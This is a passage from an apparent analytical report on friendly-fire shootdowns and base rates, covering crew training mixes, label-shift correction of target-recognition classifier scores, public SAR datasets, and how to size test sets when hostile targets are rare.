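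A crew can learn that attackers are rare much faster than it can learn to fight them. In two hours of traffic at a hostile share of 1 per cent, it would see 200 tracks, including two attackers on average. That is enough to show that the 50 per cent share from earlier practice no longer applies, though not enough to distinguish 1 per cent from 0.02 per cent. Trainers can therefore use one mix of traffic to teach the crew to fight and another to correct its expectation of how often attackers appear.

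### Four ways to correct the expectation

Trainers could divide the training into blocks and tell the crew the hostile share in each. The crew might train first on an even mix and then on the traffic it will meet where it will deploy. Hawley and Mares recommend a similar sequence, but because they want crews to master clear cases before they face confusing ones. They also cite a warning by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker that trainees may assume the few situations they see in training represent everything they will meet in the field. This warning is the closest the two Army reports come to describing the base-rate problem.

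Telling a crew what share of contacts will be hostile probably won't be enough. In the road-hazard experiments, drivers who knew that hazards would be rare hardly changed their criterion unless they also got feedback on their answers. The realistic block should therefore come last and include feedback. That block could also make a crew too reluctant to call a contact hostile, since laboratory volunteers carried over a strict criterion as well as a loose one. A good final block would include a change of situation, such as a quiet patrol that turns into a gun battle, so that the crew practises both raising and lowering its expectation of hostile contacts.

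A second remedy is to train crews on long, quiet watches in which attacks are rare. These watches reproduce the boredom as well as the base rate, and they let instructors see whether a crew notices an attack after hours of harmless traffic. But they take a lot of time, and they may show that a crew misses attacks without making it better at noticing them, since Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise an automatic system.

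Crews could use quiet watches for training by following real air traffic with the launchers disabled, while instructors occasionally insert a simulated attacker. Airports do something similar when they insert fictional weapons into X-ray images. With Oman's traffic of about 250 airliners a day in July 1988, one simulated attacker a day would have made 0.4 per cent of the aircraft hostile and given a crew 30 attackers a month. Crews would also have seen how real airliners behave, including the late and off-centre ones that a scenario writer might not think of.

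The third remedy is better feedback. Hawley's team wanted instructors to tell trainees promptly whether a decision was right and why. The laboratory evidence also favours immediate feedback over a summary at the end. In a simulator, an instructor can stop the exercise as soon as the crew fires on an airliner and review the readings that should have led them to hold fire. The instructor should also point out when a crew was right to hold fire, because otherwise the crew gets no sign that the decision was correct.

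Feedback is harder to get right when the simulated computer makes mistakes. If instructors labelled a friendly jet as a missile in half of the drills, Patriot crews could conclude that half of all missile labels are false. Most of the ballistic missile labels that crews acted on in Iraq were correct, so crews that doubtful might wait too long to fire. Hawley and colleagues describe the goal as a "fine line between blind faith and wholesale mistrust" and recommend telling crews how reliable the system is and which conditions cause it to fail. A crew could then doubt an anti-radiation missile label on an aircraft descending towards a friendly airfield without distrusting every other label.

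The last option is to keep the attackers but change the scoring, so that shooting at a harmless aircraft loses the crew many points. The formula for the best criterion gives the size of the penalty needed. Suppose 80 per cent of tracks are hostile in the drill and 1 per cent in the field. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad in the field, the drill penalty for a false alarm would have to be 396 times that for a miss. If a miss in the field is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the drill penalty for a false alarm would have to be only about four times that for a miss.

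A training exercise could plausibly use a fourfold penalty, but the larger one would lead to absurd results. With a sensitivity of 2, the crew in the earlier example would do best to let nine out of ten simulated attackers through, so it would get little practice at stopping them. It would also meet so few harmless aircraft that a single mistake could decide its score. In addition, people tend to adjust too little when payoffs change.

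The most promising approach is probably to train crews on an even mix first to build skill, then on realistic traffic with immediate feedback. Penalties for wrong engagements would help in both stages, because they stop a crew from earning a perfect score by firing at everything. This recommendation rests on arithmetic and laboratory tasks. Hawley's two training reports draw on research into expertise and observations of Patriot units, but they don't compare crews trained in these different ways.

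### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American jet. The ship was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, whose jets had just attacked the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed group in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles. The crew of the Gettysburg mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier for missiles and fired at both. The two men in the first jet ejected safely, and the missile fired at the second jet passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

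U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), published a year later, lists three contributory factors: too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier's group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means speaking up firmly when a colleague seems to be making a mistake. The Vincennes had a similar weakness. When an officer there suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, the captain only raised a hand.

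The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Its crew was in charge of the group's air defence but did not help plan the attack on the Houthis. Task & Purpose reported that the group had also had fewer chances to train before deploying than it expected, and that investigators found this made it harder for the ship and the jets to work together. An official from the group told investigators that he would have liked more than two days of sailing together, because the ships had to move through a list of exercises without time to correct what didn't work.

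The ship's identification equipment (IFF) had also broken down repeatedly, as had Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new watch took over while the jets were returning and did not know about the IFF fault. Its members saw the jets as unknown contacts, although they should have recognized them as friendly from other information.

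A crew that does not know its IFF is broken can reason correctly and still badly overestimate the probability of an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten tracks like these is hostile, that a working system gets a reply from 98 per cent of friendly jets, and that attackers never reply. A missing reply is then 50 times as likely from an attacker as from a friendly jet, and it raises the probability of an attack from 10 to 85 per cent. If the system is broken and gets no replies from anyone, a missing reply is not evidence of an attack, and the probability stays at 10 per cent.

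Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigators as blaming "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. It also reports that observers on the ship thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. If that had been true, almost any aircraft still approaching the carrier would have been an attacker. The crew's base rate of hostiles for those tracks was therefore close to 100 per cent, whatever mix it had trained on.

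The published findings don't give the share of hostile tracks in the cruiser's exercises. The investigators complained that the crew had practised too little with the aircraft it was supposed to protect, which is closer to a gap in what the training covered than to an excess of hostile tracks. Recent combat also gave the crew good reason to expect missiles, because the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023.

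The investigators mostly blamed the captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense (2025). They also faulted excessive reliance on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Army made much the same criticism of its Patriot crews in 2003. A Navy officer told TWZ that the service has started 15 training initiatives since the shootdown. It has also spent more than $55 million on faults in Aegis, including an IFF problem that affected other ships. The officer did not say whether the new training includes more friendly aircraft.

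### Kuwait, March 2026

On the morning of 2 March 2026, early in the American war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026), a statement issued soon afterwards, blamed Kuwaiti air defences and said that Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones had been attacking at the time.

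A pilot may have made the mistake. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed people who believed that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. US Central Command would not comment on this during the investigation. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* reported in September 2026 that the Congressional Research Service, which does research for American lawmakers, listed all three jets as lost to friendly fire.

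The Kuwaitis had strong reasons to expect an attack. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that an Iranian drone had just killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait and that Kuwaiti forces were on high alert. Investigators were checking whether the jets' IFF had worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the planned flight routes and whether the two sides could communicate. These accounts do not describe how the Kuwaitis had trained.

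## What does a target-recognition model learn from a hostile-heavy dataset?

Automatic target recognition is software that detects and classifies military targets in radar, infrared or optical data. In 2003, Patriot's computer classified tracks with rules that programmers had written, but most researchers now build models that learn from labelled examples. Because these examples are a fixed set of files, an engineer can count how many are hostile, whereas no public source gives the hostile share of the tracks that the crews in 1988 or 2003 trained on. If most of the examples are hostile, the model's hostile scores will be too high in places where hostile tracks are rare.

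### How the training mix gets into the scores

A classifier typically gives each track a score between 0 and 1 for being hostile. Training adjusts the model to minimise its average loss, a penalty for wrong scores. The usual penalty for a score of q is −ln(q) if the track is hostile and −ln(1 − q) if it is not. The penalty for a hostile track is about 0.05 if the model scores it 0.95 and 4.6 if the model scores it 0.01.

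Suppose the training set has 1,000 tracks, of which 800 are hostile. Suppose too that some tracks look exactly alike to the model, and that this appearance occurs in 47.5 per cent of hostile tracks and 10 per cent of the others. That makes 380 hostile tracks and 20 non-hostile ones. The model has to give all 400 the same score, so its average loss on them is

−0.95 ln(q) − 0.05 ln(1 − q)

The best score q is 0.95, the hostile share of the 400 tracks, so it depends on how many hostile tracks the dataset's makers included. For a track that carried no information, the best score would be 0.80.

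Now suppose the model is used where 100 of 10,000 tracks are hostile. That appearance still occurs in 47.5 per cent of hostile tracks and 10 per cent of the others, or about 48 hostile tracks and 990 non-hostile ones. Only 4.6 per cent of the tracks that look like this are hostile, but the model's estimated probability is still 0.95.

### Correcting the scores

This example is a case of label shift, in which the classes change in frequency but each class still looks the same. Engineers can then correct the scores without retraining the model. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model reports are the odds of a hostile track in the training set (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the same in the field, so only the prior odds need replacing:

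corrected odds = reported odds × (field prior odds / training prior odds)

A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. The prior odds were 4 to 1 in training and are 1 to 99 in the field, which is 396 times lower, so the engineer divides 19 by 396. This gives odds of 0.048, or a probability of 4.6 per cent, which matches the count above. With more than two classes, the engineer multiplies each class's score by its field share divided by its training share, then rescales the scores to add up to one. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker already called this formula "well-known" in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002).

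| Score from a model trained on 80% hostile tracks | Corrected, 10% hostile in the field | Corrected, 1% hostile in the field |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 35% | 4.6% |
| 0.99 | 73% | 20% |
| 0.999 | 97% | 72% |

The correction multiplies the odds for every track by the same factor, so the ranking of tracks by apparent threat stays the same. It has the same effect as moving the criterion. A corrected value of 4.6 per cent can still justify calling a track hostile. If a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, the crew should call any track hostile once the probability is above about 1 per cent.

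Engineers have run into this problem in working systems. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, develops software that recognises vehicles in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which are detailed pictures of the ground built from a moving radar's echoes. *Next-Gen SAR ATR*, a set of Sandia slides (Bray and Erteza, 2021), reports that an older version of the software could not calculate its confidence correctly unless users knew the "target to confuser ratio". A confuser is an object that resembles a target but isn't one.

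The correction also requires the original scores to be calibrated, so that 95 per cent of tracks with a score of 0.95 are hostile under the training mix. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that any error in the logarithm of the odds stays the same size after the correction, while the error in the probability can grow or shrink. Suppose an overconfident model gives a score of 0.999 to tracks of which 95 per cent were hostile in training, an error of about five percentage points. After correction for a field with 1 per cent hostile tracks, the score becomes 72 per cent, but the correct probability is 4.6 per cent.

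### Estimating the field mix without labels

Engineers need to know what share of tracks in the field are hostile to correct the model's scores. They often don't know this share, but they can estimate it from the model's output on unlabelled field tracks.

One method uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model assigns each true class to each possible answer. Take a model with the same error rates as the crew in the earlier example, which called 95 per cent of hostile tracks and 38 per cent of non-hostile tracks hostile. If the hostile share in the field is s, the model will call this fraction of all tracks hostile:

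0.95s + 0.38(1 − s)

If it calls 38.57 per cent of field tracks hostile, then s must be 1 per cent.

Saerens and colleagues proposed another method, expectation-maximisation (EM). It averages the model's scores over the field data to estimate the mix of classes, corrects each score with that estimate, and repeats both steps until the estimate settles. They tested both methods on artificial data, using a neural network trained on two equally common classes. When the first class made up 10 per cent of the test data, EM estimated its share at 14.7 per cent and the confusion matrix at 18.1 per cent. Correcting the scores with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1 to 93.6 per cent, close to the 94.0 per cent achieved with the true share. The gain was larger on medical records of diabetes, where accuracy rose from 67.4 to 76.3 per cent.

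On the artificial data, both methods gave estimates that were slightly biased towards the training mix. A model trained mostly on hostile tracks might therefore overestimate the hostile share in the field, leaving part of the original error in place. Newer methods exist, but *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes these two as dominant. It reports that its own method beats EM on two standard datasets of small images.

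*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves that the confusion-matrix method approaches the right answer as data accumulate, even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated. The paper also uses the model's outputs to detect a change in the mix. In its example, a model that normally finds pneumonia in 0.1 per cent of chest X-rays starts finding it in 5 per cent, which must reflect a change in the patients because the model is the same.

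The proof assumes that each class looks the same in the field as in training, that every class in the field appears in the training data, and that the model can tell the classes apart to some extent. Even when all three conditions hold, a hostile share of 1 per cent is hard to measure. With 10,000 field tracks, the estimate in the example would typically be off by almost a percentage point through chance alone. If a small change in appearance raised the model's false-alarm rate in the field from 38 to 40 per cent, the method would report a hostile share of 4.5 per cent instead of 1.

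An aircraft type missing from the training data causes a larger error. Suppose again that 990 of the 10,000 field tracks are airliners that look exactly like attackers. The confusion-matrix method would count them all as hostile and estimate that 10.9 per cent of tracks are hostile. An engineer who used that figure would correct a score of 0.95 to 37 per cent, although only about 3 per cent of the tracks with that score would be hostile.

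Researchers have tried to extend the methods to this situation. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) allows one new class in the field, as long as the familiar ones look the same as before. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) shows that the conditions earlier researchers relied on are not enough if the familiar classes may also change in other ways.

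In air defence, any estimate of the hostile base rate is also an average over the recording period, so a figure from a quiet month would be too low for a ship in a gun battle.

### Resampling, reweighting and logit adjustment

During training, engineers often try to deal with class imbalance, in which some classes have far more examples than others. In resampling, they discard examples of the common class (undersampling) or repeat examples of the rare one (oversampling). SMOTE, a variant of oversampling, creates artificial examples of the rare class by blending real ones. In reweighting, they leave the dataset unchanged but increase the weight of the rare class in the loss.

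With the usual loss, resampling and reweighting both produce scores that suit a new, artificial mix of classes. If an engineer balances the hostile-heavy dataset so that each class counts for half, the score of 0.95 drops to 0.83, which is closer to the correct field value of 0.046 but still far too high. Balancing divides the odds by 4, but the full correction is a factor of 396, so a factor of 99 remains.

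*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* measured how these corrections affect calibration, using simulations and data on ovarian cancer. Undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE all made the models strongly overestimate the probability of the rarer outcome. None made the models better at distinguishing patients with the outcome from those without it. Moving the classification threshold of an uncorrected model gave a balance of false positives and false negatives similar to that of the corrected models.

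In a hostile-heavy dataset, harmless tracks are the rare class, so balancing the data makes a model less likely to call a track hostile. Most research on class imbalance deals with the opposite case, where the rare class is the one people want to find, such as a disease, and the remedies make a model more likely to report it. Engineers can also create a hostile-heavy mix by oversampling targets. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes TRANSAR, a system that oversamples targets early in training, then gradually moves to a balanced mix.

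In logit adjustment, an engineer subtracts the logarithm of each class's training share from the model's raw score for that class, called a logit, which is on a logarithmic scale. This removes the training mix from the scores, so they suit a field in which all classes are equally common. According to *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021), a survey, this minimises the average error per class, so a mistake on a rare class counts for more than one on a common class. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) describes a general version, in which the engineer also adds the logarithm of each class's expected share in the field. For two classes, this is the correction formula above. The adjusted scores are calibrated if the original scores were calibrated and the engineer enters the right share.

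Combining the methods can correct the same imbalance twice. If an engineer balances the data and then applies the full factor of 396, the track from the example comes out at 1.2 per cent instead of 4.6. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) found a similar problem with small photographs in 100 classes, where the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest.

| Method | Accuracy, common classes | Accuracy, rare classes | Accuracy, all classes |
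|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 64.3% | 18.2% | 45.8% |
| Logit adjustment | 62.4% | 26.1% | 47.2% |
| Both | 48.7% | 31.4% | 45.0% |

To avoid such errors, the engineer can measure the class mix that the trained model's scores imply. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) does this by averaging the scores, then corrects for that average instead of the class counts. On two large photograph collections, this correction raised the accuracy of existing models by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points.

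### Why reweighting can't supply missing examples

All these methods assume that the training examples of each class are typical of that class in the field. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes that this assumption often fails for classes with few examples, because a handful of images covers too little of a class's variety.

The 200 non-hostile tracks in the hostile-heavy dataset might all be airliners at cruising height. To imitate real conditions in which 1 per cent of tracks are hostile, the engineer would count each non-hostile track 396 times. The model would then train as if it had 79,200 non-hostile tracks, but they would still all be cruising airliners.

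An experiment by Bray and Erteza shows the difference between frequency and coverage. They trained a network to separate nine types of military vehicle from natural background, then tested it on new images that included a tenth vehicle, a bulldozer. About 86 per cent of the test images were background, and the network mistook only five of the 20,325 background images for targets. It also classified all 274 bulldozer images as targets.

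The two engineers presented this as a success because they wanted to detect vehicles that the network had never trained on. To someone choosing what to attack, a bulldozer could be a false alarm. The network had plenty of harmless examples, but none was a vehicle, so it could not learn what separates a harmless vehicle from a hostile one. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) describes earlier research in which the same type of bulldozer was a confuser, an object the software was supposed to reject, so the same answer could have counted as a false alarm there.

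### What public datasets contain

The bulldozer images come from MSTAR, a collection of SAR images from the 1990s. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of studies of SAR target recognition still rely on it. MSTAR's ten vehicles are four armoured personnel carriers, two tanks, an artillery vehicle, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. *Learning Efficient Representations for Enhanced Object Detection on Large-scene SAR Images* (2022) classes all ten as military.

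The truck and the bulldozer account for 598 of the 3,671 images in the standard training set. Even if both count as harmless, 84 per cent of the images show hostile vehicles, which is close to the 80 per cent in the worked example. If both count as hostile, every image shows a hostile vehicle.

| Dataset | Military types | Civilian types | Empty background |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR (1990s) | 10, including the truck and the bulldozer | None | Separate scenes, including river, sea and forest |
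| US Air Force wide-angle set | None | 33 vehicles, many of the same model | One open area |
| NUAAminiSAR (2022) | 8 vehicles and an aeroplane | None listed | None listed |
| SAR-ACD (2022) | None | 6 types of aircraft | None listed |
| ATRNet-STAR (2025) | None | 40 types of vehicle | None; every image contains a vehicle |

The figures for the wide-angle set come from *Wide Angle SAR Data for Target Discrimination Research*, by Dungan, Ash and colleagues. The set also contains 22 radar reflectors.

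A Chinese team built ATRNet-STAR, the largest of these datasets, to replace MSTAR. It contains radar images of 13 types of car, eight of bus or van, 15 of truck and four special vehicles, in five kinds of scene. The team counts 194,324 images, but Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, points out that this counts every image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, and that the public release has 97,375 distinct images.

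MSTAR, the old standard dataset, has no civilian cars, and the newer ATRNet-STAR has no weapons. None of the five datasets has enough of both to teach a model the difference between a tank and a delivery van. An engineer could merge MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR, but their resolutions and backgrounds differ, so a model could separate military from civilian vehicles by recognising which dataset an image came from.

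A US Army database of infrared and visible images includes civilian vehicles as well as people and foreign military vehicles, according to DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre.

These datasets are only indirect evidence about air defence, because they mostly show vehicles on the ground and lack the climb rates and transponder replies that Aegis and Patriot crews had to judge. Still, they show that public research on target recognition has relied on data with few harmless vehicles for about 30 years.

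### Background shortcuts

A model can also score well without learning much about the vehicle. Shaya trained networks on whole images, on images with the vehicle blacked out, and on images with everything blacked out except the area around the vehicle. The scores in the table are averages over three training runs.

| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
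| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes as in training | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, a network could identify nearly three-quarters of the vehicles from a thin border of ground at the edge of the image. Researchers had known about this weakness since 2004, and Shaya found it in the newer dataset too. When the scenes changed, the background misled the network, which did better without it.

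More data of the same general kind did not solve the problem. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, an existing network pre-trained on about 180,000 SAR images. It relied on the background even more than the first network, identifying 79.2 per cent of the MSTAR vehicles from the background alone, and scored only 16.8 per cent on whole images from new scenes. Which network does better on new scenes is uncertain, because the ATRNet-STAR team found SARATR-X slightly ahead, but scores were low in both tests.

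This kind of shortcut breaks the label-shift assumption. If a model has learned to associate a type of terrain with tanks, it will score a van on that terrain as more tank-like than it scored vans in training. An engineer can correct for the exact share of tanks in the field and still get the wrong probability for the van.

### Unfamiliar objects

Most classifiers have no "none of these" option. They use a function called softmax to turn raw scores into probabilities that add up to one across the training classes, so they have to assign an unfamiliar object to one of those classes. The highest probability can still be high in such cases.

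*Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) tested a network trained on only five of the ten MSTAR vehicles. On 3,502 test images of all ten, the highest probability the network assigned to any vehicle class did not reliably separate familiar vehicles from unfamiliar ones. The paper also warns that a method that detects one set of unfamiliar objects may fail on another.

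Adding examples of familiar vehicles only partly helps a model spot unfamiliar images. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) trained a network on seven MSTAR vehicles and tested whether it could identify the other three as unfamiliar. More images of the seven improved its performance on this test but hardly changed its ability to spot other kinds of unfamiliar image.

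Shaya studied a less extreme gap, in which the network had seen every vehicle but not from every angle. When no vehicle type had training images within 45 degrees of the test angle, the network identified 22.4 per cent of vehicles correctly. Shaya then added images at the test angle for 30 of the 40 types, keeping the number of images per type the same. Accuracy on the other ten types fell to 9.0 per cent. The network assigned 89.5 per cent of their images to one of the 30 well-covered types, compared with the 75 per cent expected from random guessing.

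All 40 types were civilian, so this experiment did not measure confusion between civilian and hostile vehicles. But if the 30 well-covered types had been weapons and the other ten ordinary trucks, the model would have labelled most pictures of the trucks as weapons. As a simple safeguard, Shaya suggests checking how far the viewing angle is from that of the nearest training image of each candidate type, and referring the case to a person if the gap is large.

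### Model and crew

The share of hostile tracks in training can influence how both a model and a crew classify tracks in the field. An engineer can calculate the share built into the model and replace it in moments, without affecting how well the model tells tracks apart. A crew's expectation is harder to measure, and the road-hazard experiments suggest that it is hard to change just by telling the crew the true share.

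Engineers can also run a controlled experiment, which is missing for the shootdowns. They can train one copy of a model on mostly hostile tracks and another on realistic traffic, then test both on the same recorded tracks and count the false alarms. Any consistent difference over repeated runs comes from the training data.

Crews keep learning after their training ends, as the Vincennes crew did from warnings and fighting in the Gulf. A model that no longer updates would learn nothing from either. Rumours would not affect it, but it would also use the same hostile share during a battle as on a quiet day unless somebody changed the figure. The intelligence warnings that influenced the crew could also influence that person.

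People also classify the same item differently depending on what appears alongside it, according to research that Lipton and colleagues mention. A standard classifier gives the same image the same score every time, which is a drawback when several units use the same model. The captains of the Vincennes and the Sides disagreed about Flight 655, but two ships running identical software on identical data would make the same mistake.

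Gaps in training are difficult for both a crew and a model, but the crew has more ways around them. It can question a pilot by radio, ask another unit, remember similar flights or notice that a track fits none of the usual patterns. A model that has never trained on a departing airliner needs new examples, and someone has to notice that they are missing.

The display should state what hostile share a model's score assumes, because otherwise the base rate may be allowed for twice or not at all. An operator who takes an uncorrected score of 0.95 at face value will badly overestimate the danger in ordinary traffic. If the engineers have already corrected the scores, an operator who discounts them again because attackers are rare will underestimate it. A track with a corrected probability of 72 per cent would then seem to have less than a 1 per cent chance of being hostile.

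## How should a test set be built when real targets are rare?

A test set is the collection of cases evaluators use to score a system. As with a training set, its makers choose what share of the cases are hostile, and some scores are valid only for that share. Evaluators can still learn a lot from an unrealistic mix if they report the right measures and include enough harmless cases.

### Which scores survive a change of mix

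Suppose a system has a hit rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. The table shows how it would score on test sets with different shares of hostiles. F1, a popular summary score, combines precision and hit rate and is low if either is low.

| Hostile share | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 2% | 95.6% | 99.5% | 97.2% |
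| 50% | 95% | 2% | 96.5% | 97.9% | 96.4% |
| 1% | 95% | 2% | 98.0% | 32.4% | 48.3% |
| 0.02% | 95% | 2% | 98.0% | 0.9% | 1.9% |

Evaluators calculate the hit rate from hostile tracks alone and the false-alarm rate from non-hostile tracks alone, so neither rate depends on the proportion of hostile tracks in the test set. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one rate against the other, so it does not depend on that proportion either. This assumes pure label shift, in which the proportion of hostile tracks changes but the distribution of track characteristics within each class stays the same.

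Precision and F1 collapse as attackers become rare, while accuracy rises slightly, because this system is better at recognising harmless tracks than hostile ones.

Evaluators can calculate field precision from a balanced test. A precision of 97.9 per cent means 47.5 correct "hostile" calls for every wrong one. If 1 per cent of targets in the field are hostile, instead of half, that ratio is divided by 99. It falls to 0.48 to 1, which is a precision of 32 per cent. Engineers correct a model's scores in the same way.

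The Pentagon's rules for operational tests of AI-enabled systems are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). Test strategies must include "model metrics such as accuracy, precision, and recall", where recall is another name for the hit rate. Two of these three measures change with the mix. The false-alarm rate isn't on the list, though testers may add further measures. A reader who has all three figures to enough decimal places can recover what is missing:

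hostile share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

For the balanced test this gives 0.035/0.07, or 50 per cent, and the false-alarm rate follows from that. The calculation would be much easier if testers stated how many hostile and non-hostile cases they used.

People often summarise the ROC curve by the area under it, which covers false-alarm rates from 0 to 100 per cent, but air defence can tolerate only very low rates. About 0.005 per cent of coalition flights over Iraq in 2003 ended in a Patriot shootdown. A test with 500 harmless cases can't register any false-alarm rate between zero and 0.2 per cent, so two systems could look identical in the test and differ greatly at the low rates that matter.

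### False alarms per hour and per square kilometre

A crew also needs to know how often the system will raise a false alarm, which is the false-alarm rate multiplied by the number of harmless tracks in a given time. At a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, a system that saw all of Oman's 250 or so daily commercial flights in July 1988 would raise about five false alarms a day, and a crew could probably check each one. With the nearly 1,400 coalition flights a day over Iraq in 2003, it would raise about 28.

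Counting false alarms per hour also avoids disputes over what counts as one case. A system that reclassifies a track every ten seconds for five minutes makes 30 classifications. If 0.01 per cent of these are false alarms, and the errors are independent, about 0.3 per cent of flights will trigger at least one. A manufacturer could truthfully quote either percentage, but the number of false alarms per hour would be the same.

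For software that searches images of the ground, the equivalent measure is false alarms per square kilometre. The Sandia network that misclassified a bulldozer as a target also misclassified five of 20,325 background images (0.025 per cent) as targets. If each image covered a square 50 metres wide, that would be about one false alarm per ten square kilometres, and an analyst searching 1,000 square kilometres would have about 100 to check. If the squares were 100 metres wide, the same percentage would give the analyst about 25.

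Both measures depend on where the test is run. A count from an empty desert is a poor guide to the count in a city full of lorries. Evaluators should also publish the false-alarm rate for each type of harmless object, so that users can combine these rates with figures for their own local traffic.

### How many harmless cases are enough?

Suppose a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials. If its true error rate is q, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is the value of q at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

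(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = −3.0. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so the bound is about 3/n.

The table applies this to the coalition flights of 2003, rounded to 41,000. The first row uses the exact formula, since the shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials.

| Harmless passes without a mistake | Upper bound on the error rate | False engagements in 41,000 flights at that rate |
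|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 18,500 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 246 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 25 |
| 123,000 | 0.0024% | 1 |

A clean run of 500 passes can't rule out 246 mistaken engagements. To show that the expected number is below one, testers would need more than 123,000 clean passes. Even then, a system whose error rate was at the upper bound set by those passes would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one mistaken engagement.

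A single error in the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n. One error in 500 passes is compatible with as many as 389 false engagements, and the testers would need about 195,000 passes, instead of 123,000, to bring that limit down to one.

Flying 123,000 aircraft past a radar for a test is impractical. At five minutes each, one after another, the flights would take 14 months without a break. The radar could instead track airliners that are already flying. If it could follow 250 a day, it would track 123,000 in about 16 months. Several radars in different places would take less time.

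A test set needs far fewer hostile tracks than harmless ones because buyers accept a higher rate of misses than of mistaken engagements. Testers can show a miss rate below 5 per cent with about 60 hostile tracks if the system misses none, but showing a false-alarm rate below 0.005 per cent takes about 60,000 harmless tracks without a false alarm. Such a test would have a thousand harmless tracks for every hostile one.

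Testers choose the ratio of hostile to non-hostile tracks based on the error rates they want to demonstrate, and it needn't match the ratio in the field. Copying the field ratio would often be a mistake. If 0.02 per cent of tracks were hostile, a test set of 1,000 would probably contain no attackers.

### When 500 passes are worth 20

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, but 500 passes by the same jet along the same approach are close to one trial repeated 500 times. Most software gives the same answer each time it processes the same recording, so replaying a recording adds nothing. The rules that classified a descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile might have classified any number of level flights correctly.

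Statisticians who design surveys have a formula for this problem. If each aircraft type makes m passes, and the results for one type have a correlation of ρ (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), then

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If testers fly ten types 50 times each, and results for passes of the same type have a correlation of 0.5, the 500 passes give about as much information as 20 independent ones. The upper bound on the error rate then rises from 0.6 to about 15 per cent. Flying 250 types twice each would give as much information as 333 independent passes and a bound of 0.9 per cent.

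A "type" can mean a combination of aircraft, flight path and transponder condition, so a test set can include 250 types even though most battlefields don't have that many types of aircraft overhead. A Tornado that descends with a dead transponder should count as a different type from one that cruises with a working transponder. Testers also have to guess how correlated mistakes are, because they can't tell from a run with no mistakes whether mistakes would have come in clusters.

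### Strata, recordings and simulations

In stratified sampling, testers divide harmless traffic into groups (strata), test each group separately, and weight the results by each group's share of field traffic. The figures below are invented.

| Group | Share of harmless field traffic | Passes tested | False alarms | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner at cruising height | 90% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
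| Airliner just after take-off | 9% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Friendly jet with a failed transponder | 1% | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

Pooling the results would give a false-alarm rate of 10.7 per cent. The weighted rate is 0.57 per cent, and more than half of it comes from jets with failed transponders, which make up 1 per cent of the traffic. A random sample of 3,000 flights would have included only about 30 of these jets.

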